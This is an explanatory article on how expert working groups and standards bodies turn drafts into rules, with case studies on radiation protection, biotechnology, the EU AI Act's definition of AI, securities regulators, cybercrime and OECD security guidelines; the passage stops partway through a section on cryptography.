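# How expert working groups shape regulatory standards for emerging technologies

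## What are expert working groups, and how do their drafts become rules?

An expert working group is a committee of officials, specialists or both that drafts guidance or standards for others to adopt. Its members come from several countries or organisations. Many rules for new technologies begin in such groups, often before any parliament debates them.

A recent example comes from the European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act in May 2023, while it was still a bill. A joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society drafted them. The first result, EN 18286, sets out how companies that provide AI systems should run their quality management.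 CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal. No parliament voted on the text, and companies don't have to use it, but authorities must now presume that a company that follows it meets the duties it covers.

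### Four kinds of group

Some groups consist of national officials. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, sets minimum standards for bank regulation. Its 45 members are central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, an overview by KNF, Poland's financial supervisor. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the institution, typically a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor. These officials generally meet three times a year. Between meetings, groups of senior staff steer the work, and working groups of experts from the same institutions handle the technical side.

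Political scientists call this sort of arrangement a transgovernmental network, in which national regulators or civil servants cooperate regularly and directly, not through foreign ministries. *An accountability deficit?*, a study of Dutch officials in four European networks, sorts such networks by function. Members of information networks swap experience, while members of enforcement networks help each other apply existing rules. Harmonisation networks, whose members write common standards, take the most regulatory power away from the individual state. The researchers expected one harmonisation network, the association of western European nuclear regulators, to answer to elected politicians, since its standards affect national policy and its members run it themselves, but they found that the politicians did not hold the civil servants to account. In the other three networks, officials were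 accountable, as predicted, to professional peers, to superiors at home or under externally set rules.

A second kind of group is the panel of independent specialists. Members of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the classic example, serve as scientists and physicians rather than as delegates of their governments. Such specialists often share training and assumptions as well as knowledge, and the political scientist Peter Haas called this kind of network an epistemic community.

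Standards development organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC, produce technical standards, which specify how to build, test, measure or manage something. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The best-known international organisations are ISO and IEC, which together cover most industries, and the engineers' association IEEE. IEEE has its own members, whereas ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, some of which are government agencies and some independent (Kerry, 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*). All of them rely on voluntary consensus, and the participants with a stake in the result usually lead the drafting. By March 2024, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had issued 17 standards and reports and had 27 more in progress.

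Mixed groups deliberately include both regulators and the industries they regulate. For example, the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes guidelines for testing medicines, includes drug regulators and associations of pharmaceutical companies.

The kinds of working group overlap. Commission officials attend meetings of the European AI standards committee as counsellors and observers but do not draft, and experts join by applying through their national standards body. Outsiders can find it hard to see how a private body doing public work operates. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on this point in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

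None of these groups can legislate. Much of what they write is soft law, meaning guidance without legal force that governments or firms nevertheless follow. Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Yet countries, including non-members, widely implement its standards, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* observes.

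### From draft to rule

Some standards spread without help from the law. Railway companies have their own reasons to adopt a common gauge, as Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, because no train can use a line built from track of different gauges. Companies have no such incentive to adopt safety standards, because they bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Roberts and Ziosi argue that safety standards therefore typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure behind them. That pressure can come in at least five ways.

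The simplest route from draft to rule is national adoption of an agreed text. The Basel Committee publishes a draft, normally takes comments for 90 days, settles the final version by consensus and sets a deadline. Each member country then writes the standard into its own law through its usual rule-making process. The standard is a minimum, so a country may go further. A member can withhold its consent in the committee, and a national legislature or regulator can decline to enact the agreed text. No court will punish the country for that, but its officials have promised to implement the standard and undergo peer reviews. Reviewers will see the gap, and the officials will have to explain it to the people with whom they negotiate the next text.

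Countries can also adopt a draft in two more binding ways. A legislature can cite a technical standard in a statute, which, as Roberts and Ziosi note, in effect makes a voluntary standard mandatory. Governments can also turn a committee's draft into a treaty, as they did with the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. Any state can refuse to ratify, but it then stays outside the cooperation that the treaty sets up.

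Food standards become rules less directly, through a trade treaty. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body under two United Nations agencies, writes standards on additives, pesticide residues, contaminants and hygiene. These are only recommendations by themselves, but the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* obliges members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist. The agreement, which also covers animal and plant health, took effect on 1 January 1995, together with the WTO itself (WTO, 2014). An annex names Codex as the source of the food safety standards. Because it names Codex rather than specific documents, it also covers standards that Codex adopted after 1995.

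Suppose that a country limits a pesticide residue in imported fruit. If its limit conforms to the Codex standard, the treaty deems the limit necessary to protect health and presumes it lawful. If the country wants a stricter limit, it may have one, but it has to back the limit with scientific evidence and an assessment of the risk. Where the science is still insufficient it may act provisionally, provided that it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. It must also:

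- notify other members of the proposal at an early stage and take their comments into account, if the limit may significantly affect their trade;
- explain its reasons to any exporting country that asks;
- defend the limit in WTO dispute settlement if an exporter brings a case, before a panel that should seek advice from scientific experts.

Every government has the right to refuse a Codex standard, but one that does so faces paperwork, has to provide proof and risks losing a trade dispute. Copying the standard avoids nearly all of this, which gives a country with few toxicologists a strong reason to copy. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product rules more generally, gives governments a weaker incentive to follow international standards. Roberts and Ziosi describe broad exceptions for cases where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate,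 and national rules diverge in practice.

EN 18286 took the route that EU lawyers call presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the sequence. The Commission first asks the standards organisations to cover specific legal requirements. For the AI Act it named ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The organisations then draft and publish the standard. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a system built to that standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts the company's compliance. Codes of practice, which the Commission also uses to help companies comply,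 do not create this presumption.

The Commission can withhold the reference, which leaves the standard an ordinary voluntary document. A company can also choose not to follow the standard and meet the Act's requirements in its own way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption, which takes more work and makes the outcome less certain. An international standard might not work as a substitute. The Commission requested a new standard on quality management because the goals and definitions in the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act's.

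A drafting committee has no vote on legislation, but finishing its standards late can help to delay when the law applies. The EU, for example, postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly to give the standards time to appear, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

Most standards organisations are funded partly by licence fees for their documents, as Kerry explains. It is awkward to charge people to read a text that shapes legal duties. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, a judgment that the European Commission (2024) cites in a later decision on medical-device standards. The Commission has since proposed free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, but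 the European Parliament and the member states must still agree.

Peer review with published ratings works mainly through reputation. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, sends assessors from other countries to examine a country's laws and practice. They rate the country on each recommendation, and the results are public. The Task Force also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. No treaty compels a government to change its law, but foreign banks treat customers and payments from a listed country as riskier and check them more closely or turn them away. The Basel Committee's reviews are similar, but they examine its own members.

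The last route is through private parties and the courts. A large buyer may insist that its suppliers hold a certificate, and Roberts and Ziosi describe sectors in which a few dominant firms change the conduct of a whole supply chain this way. An insurer can make cover conditional on meeting a standard. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can treat a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. A company can refuse to follow the standard, but it then loses the contract, pays more for insurance or is in a weaker position when something goes wrong. This pressure varies widely between markets. Roberts and Ziosi expect it to be weaker for AI, because so many industries use the same models that no single group of buyers has much leverage. The 50 AI standards experts they interviewed reported low adoption of international AI standards so far.

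Most bodies rely on one main route, though several combine two.

| Body | Field | Members | Output | Main route to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Commission on Radiological Protection | Radiation protection | Independent specialists | Recommendations | National law, often through international and EU safety standards |
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | Food | Governments | Standards, guidelines, codes of practice | Reference in the WTO's sanitary agreement |
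| Basel Committee | Banking | Central banks and supervisors | Minimum standards, guidelines | National adoption, with peer review |
| Financial Action Task Force | Money laundering | Mainly governments | Recommendations | National adoption, with published ratings |
| Council of Europe expert committees | Cybercrime | Government experts | Draft treaties | Ratification by states |
| OECD expert groups | Biotechnology, nanomaterials | National officials and experts | Guidance, test methods | National adoption; mutual acceptance of test data |
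| International Council for Harmonisation | Medicines | Regulators and industry associations | Guidelines | Adoption by drug regulators |
| JARUS (Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems) | Drones | National aviation authorities | Recommendations | Adoption by aviation regulators |
| ISO and IEC | Most industries, including AI | National standards bodies | Technical standards | Contracts, certification, citation in law |
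| CEN and CENELEC | Most industries, including AI | National standards bodies | European standards | Presumption of conformity |

### Two approaches to regulation

A drafting group has to choose what sort of rule to write. Under an enforcement approach, the rule requires or forbids certain conduct, and authorities focus on detecting and punishing breaches. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the example of a sandwich chain that must label its allergens, faces unannounced visits from local officers and risks prosecution if it mislabels a sandwich.

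A risk-based approach scales duties and supervision to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes draft guidance on the AI Act that treats software for tuning the combustion in a gas appliance as high-risk, even if its maker sells it as a way to save fuel, because a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, a fire or an explosion. Most smart-home devices are not high-risk, since their failure would leave the owner with a cold room or a higher bill. A law can combine the two approaches, as the AI Act does by grading its duties by risk and setting fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover for breaking them.

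## How do expert groups set the agenda and the framing of policy?

Before a committee can choose between banning conduct and grading risks, someone has to define the problem. A genetically modified crop might be a hazard because of how breeders made it or because of what it does in a field, and the two answers lead to different laws. Most officials can't settle such questions themselves, so they ask specialists, whose answers can determine which rules anyone considers.

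### Haas's account of expert influence

The standard account comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

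- values, which give them a reason to act together;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and therefore about which policies would change it;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for judging evidence in their field;
- a policy enterprise, a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

A whole profession usually does not qualify. Cardiologists, for example, agree on what makes a good clinical trial but may want different things from health policy.

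In Haas's account, expert influence begins with officials' uncertainty about the problem itself, more than about other governments' intentions. Officials facing a threat to the ozone layer, for example, need to know how the process works, what else it affects and what would probably happen if they acted. Raw data won't tell them this, so they turn to specialists who can interpret it. The specialists' advice reflects their wider view of the world, including their idea of what a solution looks like.

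Haas also claimed that expert advice can change what a government wants. Specialists may tell officials where their country's interests lie, or point out the aspects of an issue from which officials can work this out. Those officials then persuade other governments, and national policies converge. If the specialists also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the uncertainty that led governments to consult them.

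Trade in services shows how experts might set the policy agenda. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarises a study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis from Haas's special issue. Governments had not thought of services as something countries traded and saw opening these markets as risky. A group of experts persuaded them that liberalisation would bring broad benefits, and services became part of world trade negotiations. Once governments had accepted the idea, the experts' influence faded. If Drake and Nicolaïdis are right, the experts gave governments a new goal as well as a way of reaching it.

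Powerful governments can choose which experts to hear. A minister who wants looser rules can usually find qualified people who favour them, and policy will then match the advice only because the minister picked the advisers. Haas conceded part of this objection. He wrote that expert networks affect the form of specific policies, but that how far governments follow them depends strongly on the international distribution of power. He based this partly on John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists behind the postwar economic settlement, who could turn their agreement into policy only in areas away from the main political fights. Separating persuasion from selection requires cases in which experts moved a powerful government away from what it had first wanted, and these are hard to find.

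Another objection is that some common rules benefit one country at another's expense. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes networks of regulators in banking, securities and competition policy, which can work well when every country gains from a common rule. But if the rule moves business from one country's banks to another's, the losing country has little reason to adopt it, and the network cannot force it to.

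Members of expert groups also have their own institutions to protect. *International Organization*'s contributors treated bank regulators as only "epistemic-like", and the same caution applies to many committees of officials. *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics* argues that much research on transnational governance is too optimistic because it neglects rivalry between agencies. It cites Mark Thatcher's argument that the European Commission promoted new EU agencies in sectors where it had few powers and resisted them where it had many. National regulators often preferred loose networks to EU agencies because they feared losing power. An official who describes a problem as one for voluntary cooperation may believe it, but that description also protects the official's job.

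Researchers had mostly applied the theory to single groups of scientists, but Cross argued that other professionals, such as diplomats, could form epistemic communities too. She also treated influence as a matter of degree and suggested that more cohesive communities would have more of it. This hypothesis is useful if researchers measure cohesion before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can explain any failure by saying that the experts weren't cohesive enough.

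### Radiation protection: a causal belief becomes a rule

The International Commission on Radiological Protection fits Haas's description about as well as any organization. An international congress of radiologists founded it in 1928. It has no legal authority and selects its own members, who share a scientific literature, methods for estimating risk and a practical aim.

Its early recommendations assumed a "tolerance dose", an exposure that a healthy person could take without harm. After the Second World War its members came to doubt that such a dose existed, at least for cancer and genetic damage. They eventually built their system on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero.

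Replacing the tolerance dose with the linear model changed what regulators had to do. With a tolerance dose, a regulator finds the safe level and checks that nobody exceeds it. Under the linear model, every exposure carries some risk, and a limit of zero would close every X-ray department, so a regulator has little choice but to weigh risks against benefits. The Commission's 1977 recommendations therefore set three requirements: any use of radiation should do more good than harm, operators should keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual should receive more than a fixed limit.

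Other bodies also adopt the Commission's dose limits. In 1990 the Commission cut its limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20 over five years, after new studies of atomic bomb survivors suggested that the cancer risk was higher than previously thought. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the European Union wrote the new limit into their standards in 1996. When the Commission sharply lowered its limit for the lens of the eye in 2011, the EU adopted the change in a 2013 directive.

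The United States followed less closely. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the general approach but kept the limit of 50 millisieverts for workers. In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the agency to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model.

This supports Haas on framing. A small body of specialists changed its mind about how radiation causes harm, which led regulators in most countries to ask a different question. Bargaining between governments alone doesn't easily explain this. But cost probably mattered too. Few countries could afford to repeat the Commission's work, and many workplaces could meet the lower limit without great expense, so governments had little reason to resist. The American exception also fits Haas's concession about power, since a country with its own experts and a large nuclear industry could accept the Commission's reasoning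 without adopting the lower limit.

### Biotechnology: one recommendation, two kinds of law

Recombinant DNA techniques, which join genetic material from different sources, raised a harder problem because there was little experience of releasing the resulting organisms. In 1983 a committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, created a Group of National Experts on Safety in Biotechnology, according to the OECD's *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*. The group's 1986 report became known as the Blue Book. The experts had to compare national positions in the context of rules for handling micro-organisms, and they drew most of their safety considerations from that field rather than from crops.

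Governments endorsed the work on 16 July 1986 in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA*. They recognised that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on the use of recombinant DNA organisms and warned against "undue burdens" that might hamper the technology.

The experts had grounds for confidence about industrial uses. The vast majority of large-scale uses would involve organisms of intrinsically low risk, which a factory could handle under good industrial practice with minimal containment. Companies also had long experience of containing dangerous microbes, and could add containment to match the risk if an organism posed a higher one.

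On farming and the wider environment the governments were much more cautious. Methods for assessing risk there were less developed, and they considered general international guidelines premature. They recommended that:

- somebody independent review the potential risks of each organism, case by case, before its use in agriculture or the environment;
- developers move in steps from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials and only then to large ones;
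- countries recognise that some of them might want a notification scheme.

A footnote added that case-by-case review need not involve a national authority every time, since countries might exempt whole classes of proposals.

The US Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* on 26 June 1986, three weeks before the OECD governments adopted their recommendation. Under the framework, federal agencies would regulate biotechnology using existing laws, mainly according to the product and its intended use. A company with a new microbial pesticide would deal with the pesticide regulator, and one with a new food would deal with the food regulator. The OECD recommendation came too late to have caused this decision, though the experts' discussions may have influenced it.

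In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives specifically for genetically modified organisms, one on contained use and one on release into the environment. biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide* presents the Community's negotiations as a move against industrialised countries' general preference at the time for self-assessment over strict rules. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism had to notify a national authority and wait for consent. Whether an organism fell under the directives depended on how its genes had been altered.

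Breeders can make oilseed rape tolerate a herbicide through conventional mutation breeding or by inserting a gene. Under European Community rules, only the plant with the inserted gene needed consent for release, even if the two behaved identically in the field. American policy in principle focused on the plant's properties and use. In practice the difference was smaller, because the US Department of Agriculture's special review also applied mainly to engineered plants.

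Both the Americans and the Europeans could find support in the OECD's work. The statement that there was "no scientific basis" for special legislation suited the Americans, who had broad statutes and agencies ready to apply them. The passages on case-by-case review and step-by-step testing suited the Europeans, who wrote both principles into the release directive. The experts had agreed on how to assess an organism, but not on who must do it or whether a company should need permission. The lack of a scientific basis for a special law also didn't rule out political or commercial reasons for passing one. The Community had such a reason, because differing national laws threatened to divide its common market. Denmark, for instance, had passed a gene technology act in June 1986, weeks before the OECD governments announced that there was no scientific basis for such laws.

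Haas's theory explains why officials on both sides of the Atlantic adopted the experts' vocabulary and much of their method of assessing risk. It explains less well the decision that mattered most to companies, which was whether the technique itself should trigger a legal duty.

### Artificial intelligence: who wrote the definition?

A definition can settle much of a policy before anyone discusses duties or fines, because it determines which products a law covers. In 2018 the OECD convened an expert group on AI with more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group's work led to a recommendation that governments adopted in May 2019, which included a definition of an AI system. The European Commission later proposed a different definition for the AI Act. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, and the EU adopted a closely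 similar one in the final Act in 2024.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "Machine-based system" | "Software" made with listed techniques | "Machine-based system" | "Machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | Not specified | Techniques listed in an annex | "Infers" how to generate outputs | "Infers" how to generate outputs |
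| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Environment | "Real or virtual" | Whatever it interacts with | "Physical or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "Varying levels" | Not mentioned | Systems vary | "Varying levels" |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | "May exhibit adaptiveness" |

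Some of the changes affect which systems the definition covers. Dropping "human-defined" brings in systems that learn an objective from examples without anyone writing it down. The word "infers" helps separate AI from ordinary software, and the AI Act's preamble accordingly excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Under the Act, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that stops learning before its release still counts as AI.

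Several of the OECD's new elements appeared in EU drafts first, so the table does not show legislators simply copying experts. The Commission listed "content" among the outputs in April 2021. The member states' common position of December 2022 described a system that "infers", and the European Parliament referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023, five months before the OECD did. Some evidence does suggest that the EU followed the OECD, since it passed over a 2019 definition by its own High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the preamble to the Act calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations.

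The EU takes part in the OECD's work, so its officials could follow the revision and contribute to it. Legislators probably borrowed from OECD drafts still under discussion, and the OECD probably adjusted its text to suit a law that was nearly finished. Haas described influence as flowing from specialists to officials, but here many of the same institutions took part in both the expert work and the lawmaking. Cross's revised account, in which governments and experts often work closely together, fits this case better.

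The near-identical wording is still strong evidence that the two processes were connected. Two committees might independently choose a radiation limit of 20 because it is a round number, but they are unlikely to both come up with the phrase "infers, from the input it receives". The shared wording is weaker evidence that the experts shaped what governments wanted to do about AI. The US Congress adopted the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. That law coordinates federal research and places no safety duties on developers, whereas the EU used the later definition in a law with bans, conformity assessments and fines.

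### Measuring the influence of networks

One weakness of case studies is that researchers tend to pick cases where experts seem to have mattered. Cross notes that Anthony Zito, a sceptic, chose an easy test when he studied the EU's policy on acid rain, and even there he concluded that experts were likely to have more influence early in policymaking. Statistical studies avoid some of this bias by comparing every member of a network, including those that ignored its standards. The best-known ones concern securities regulators, who supervise stock markets. These studies measure how agreed rules spread between countries, which is the last step in Haas's chain, but they don't test whether experts put an issue on the agenda or defined it.

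Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied insider trading rules in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt such rules. Countries that belonged to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide forum, were more likely to enforce the rules after adopting them. This difference is plausible, since a powerful partner may lead a country to pass a law, while a forum that spreads good practice may help officials use it. But the ties may not have caused countries to adopt the rules, because a country that plans to attract foreign investors has good reason both to seek ties with the large markets and to ban insider trading.

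*The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2011) examines a voluntary standard from the Committee of European Securities Regulators, a network set up in 2001. The standard covered how national authorities should oversee companies' use of international accounting rules. The study measured how central each of 29 regulators was by adding up the years it had shared with every other regulator on the network's board and in its groups. It then compared this measure with how fully each country had made the standard compulsory by 2006.

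Countries whose regulators were more central had adopted more of it. The regression coefficient was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.18. This differs from zero by the usual test, but with only 29 cases the true figure could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. Most of the other countries had caught up by 2010, so centrality was associated more with how quickly countries adopted it than with how much of it they eventually adopted.

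Maggetti and Gilardi could explain 84% of the variation in centrality by the length of a country's EU membership, the size of its financial industry and the interaction of the two. Their regression on adoption omits these factors and controls only for the number of national bodies involved in enforcement, so it cannot separate the effect of centrality from theirs. Older member states may have adopted the standard early because they had more experience of European rules, and they would also look central because they had had more years to build ties.

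The direction of influence is also uncertain, because a working group of the regulators themselves wrote the standard, and those who already liked the idea had the most reason to take part. Maggetti and Gilardi suspect that regulators central to the network benefited from better information rather than from shaping the text to suit themselves. The study covers a highly organised network and its most consistently adopted standard, so Maggetti and Gilardi regard their results as a likely upper limit for networks of this kind.

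*Transnational Networks and Domestic Agencies* (van der Heijden, 2020) is the most careful attempt to deal with these problems. He followed 104 securities regulators from 2002 to 2015 as they joined an IOSCO agreement to exchange information and help each other with enforcement. Seven had signed by the end of the first year and 101 by the end of the last. He mapped the network using the regulators' bilateral cooperation agreements with each other, which grew from 300 to 663 over the period.

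Regulators who have signed an agreement may influence their partners, but they may also choose partners who resemble them. Van der Heijden therefore used a model that estimates both processes together, year by year. The model tests whether a regulator became more likely to sign after a larger share of its partners had signed, while accounting for how partnerships form.

Between 2002 and 2007, a regulator became roughly twice as likely to sign the cooperation agreement at any given time if the share of its partners that had signed rose by 30 percentage points. From 2007 to 2011, the same increase made it nearly three times as likely. Van der Heijden found no evidence that well-connected partners had more influence than others, and concluded that regulators were learning from or imitating their peers rather than yielding to well-connected ones. This need not contradict Bach and Newman. A regulator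 in a large market can put pressure on others without having many bilateral agreements, and agreeing to cooperate is a smaller concession than passing a new criminal or market law.

The design still can't show that regulators were persuaded. An agreement to exchange information becomes more useful as more of a regulator's partners join, just as a telephone does, so a regulator might sign for practical reasons without having been persuaded. IOSCO was also pressing its members to sign by 2010, in the middle of the period when the effect was strongest. Van der Heijden cautions that the agreement was a favourable case for network explanations, less demanding than, say, capital requirements for banks.

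The effect of partners disappeared between 2011 and 2015, when the regulators still outside faced more direct pressure. IOSCO put them on a watch list in 2013 and gradually removed their leadership positions, committee seats and voting rights during 2014.

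## Do expert groups favour enforcement or risk-based rules?

Some expert groups write penalties into their first draft, some never propose any, and the securities regulators in IOSCO turned to them only after a decade of voluntary cooperation. One plausible explanation is that people recommend the methods of their own profession. Prosecutors define offences and want powers to investigate them, while managers and economists compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Another explanation is the mandate a group receives from its parent body. If ministers ask for a criminal treaty, the group will probably draft one, whoever its members are.

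In the 1990s, the Council of Europe and the OECD both convened expert groups on computer security but gave them different members and instructions, so the groups can be compared.

### Cybercrime: instructions to write criminal law

The Council of Europe, a human rights and legal organisation separate from the EU, had already tried non-binding recommendations on computer crime. One in 1989 brought national definitions of some offences closer together, and another in 1995 dealt with police procedure. In November 1996 the Council's committee on crime problems decided that only a binding instrument would be efficient enough against the new crimes, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). A law professor reached a similar conclusion in a report the committee had requested.

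The committee wanted a new group of experts to cover offences committed over networks, sanctions, the responsibility of internet providers, jurisdiction, and coercive powers such as intercepting communications and searching computers. It asked for the text to be binding as far as possible. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States also joined the negotiations, according to a later Council of Europe account. The experts started in April 1997 and needed a year longer than planned. They first released a draft in April 2000, so companies and civil liberties groups could comment only after three years of work.

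The resulting treaty opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Suppose that someone in one country breaks into a hospital's computers in a second country, by way of an internet provider in a third. If all three have joined the Convention:

- each must treat the break-in as a crime, one of nine kinds of offence that the treaty defines;
- the hospital's police can ask for the provider's traffic data, which record where a communication came from, where it went and when, to be kept before the provider deletes them;
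- they can reach a contact point in the provider's country at any hour, and then request the data themselves through mutual assistance.

These powers extend beyond the nine offences to any crime with electronic evidence, so police can use them to obtain emails in a murder case. Countries must include human rights safeguards, but they decide the details.

Hardly anything in the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty depends on the size of the risk. Breaking into a bank's computer is the same offence as breaking into a home computer, although a country may limit the offence to intruders who get past security measures or act dishonestly. The treaty also places no duty on a hospital to protect its own systems. The Council acknowledged that technical protection had to accompany criminal law, but it had not asked the experts who drafted the treaty to write rules for that protection.

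Governments had mostly sent criminal-law specialists, so members' jobs could explain the result. The mandate explains it at least as well, since the parent committee had settled on a binding criminal treaty before the group existed. A later UN committee helps a little to separate the two explanations. Russia and 17 other countries proposed it in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Its members came from every region and included governments that had refused to join the Budapest Convention. They had similar instructions and also produced a treaty of offences, investigative powers and mutual assistance. But they borrowed heavily from the Budapest text, so this is not an independent result.

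### Security: how much risk is acceptable?

The OECD's expert group considered computers from their owners' point of view. The OECD's committee on information and communications policy created the group in 1990. *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems* (1992) lists government delegates, scholars of law, mathematics and computer science, and companies that sold or used computers as participants. Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired six meetings over 20 months. The group's task was to write voluntary guidelines, which the OECD's 24 member countries adopted in November 1992.

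The guidelines were meant to protect everyone who relies on information systems from harm when these fail through attack or accident. Their principle of proportionality is a fully risk-based rule. An organisation identifies and values its information, lists the possible safeguards and their costs, and weighs them against the severity and probability of harm. For example, a hospital would find that it needs expensive backups for the computers monitoring patients but not for the canteen's menu system.

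However, the same experts urged governments to punish misuse with criminal or other sanctions, set rules on jurisdiction and evidence, and provide for extradition and mutual assistance. They noted growing international agreement on which computer offences national law should cover, and cited the Council of Europe's 1989 recommendation. So a mixed group with many commercial members had asked for much of what the cybercrime experts later drafted.

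The OECD's *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems and Networks* (2002) dropped the material on criminal penalties and extradition that had appeared in the guidelines ten years earlier. They called for a "culture of security" among everyone who builds, runs or uses a network. They also made risk assessment a separate principle, used to determine an acceptable level of risk and choose safeguards accordingly. Detecting and responding to incidents remained part of the guidelines.

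The third version, the OECD's *Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity* (2015), went further. In it, governments agreed that digital security was an economic risk like any other and that senior managers, rather than technicians, should handle it. The drafters removed the prefix "cyber" because they thought it misled people into seeing these risks as special. An organisation could accept a risk, reduce it, avoid it or transfer it, for example to an insurer. Cybercrime was one item in a long list for national strategies, and that item referred governments to existing international instruments.

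The members' jobs don't explain this change well. Officials and companies took part all three times. The 2002 discussions also involved community organisations, according to Galexia. By 2015, civil society and internet engineers had formal delegations. If anything, the group became less commercial as it used more of the language of business risk.

The OECD's *The Role of the 2002 Security Guidelines* describes the revision as a "fundamental paradigm shift" in response to the open internet. This is plausible, since the owner of a permanently connected computer faces attacks from anywhere and can't expect the police to find most of the attackers. A division of labour would also explain the change, because the Budapest Convention had opened for signature eight months before the 2002 guidelines and the OECD no longer needed to ask for computer crime laws. The documents don't show which reason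 mattered more.

The risk-based approach had support outside business. *OECD Finalizes Risk Management Guidelines* (2015), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, quotes Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director responsible, as saying that "a totally secure digital environment is impossible". EPIC endorsed the guidelines because they tied risk management to transparency and human rights.

The person who accepts a risk is often not the one who suffers from it. If a company that stores hospital records decides that a small chance of a leak is acceptable, the patients bear most of the harm. In 2015 the OECD recommended that organisations consider the legitimate interests of others, but gave nobody the job of checking whether they did. When the OECD replaced much of that recommendation in 2022, governments kept risk management but asked organisations to name an owner for each risk and to be aware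 of their potential liability.

### Cryptography: police and business in one group

Encryption divided the two camps more sharply, and in 1996 the OECD convened both to discuss it. Companies wanted strong encryption to make online payments safe. Police and intelligence agencies feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The US government favoured key recovery, under which a third party holds a copy of the decryption key, which police can obtain with legal authority.

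The United States initiated the talks. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called the first expert meeting "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers", according to IEEE's *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography* (1996). American software companies were complaining that export controls on encryption were unworkable, and key recovery would suit them better if other countries required it too. Cato Institute's *US Government's Encryption Policy Dodge* also describes a domestic motive, which was that Congress would find key recovery harder to resist if other governments had accepted it. In the institute's view, the American delegates mainly represented law enforcement. In *International Views of Key Recovery* (1997), the US envoy, Aaron, said that Americans would remain free to use any encryption they liked and that the government only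 wanted to keep the legal powers it already had.

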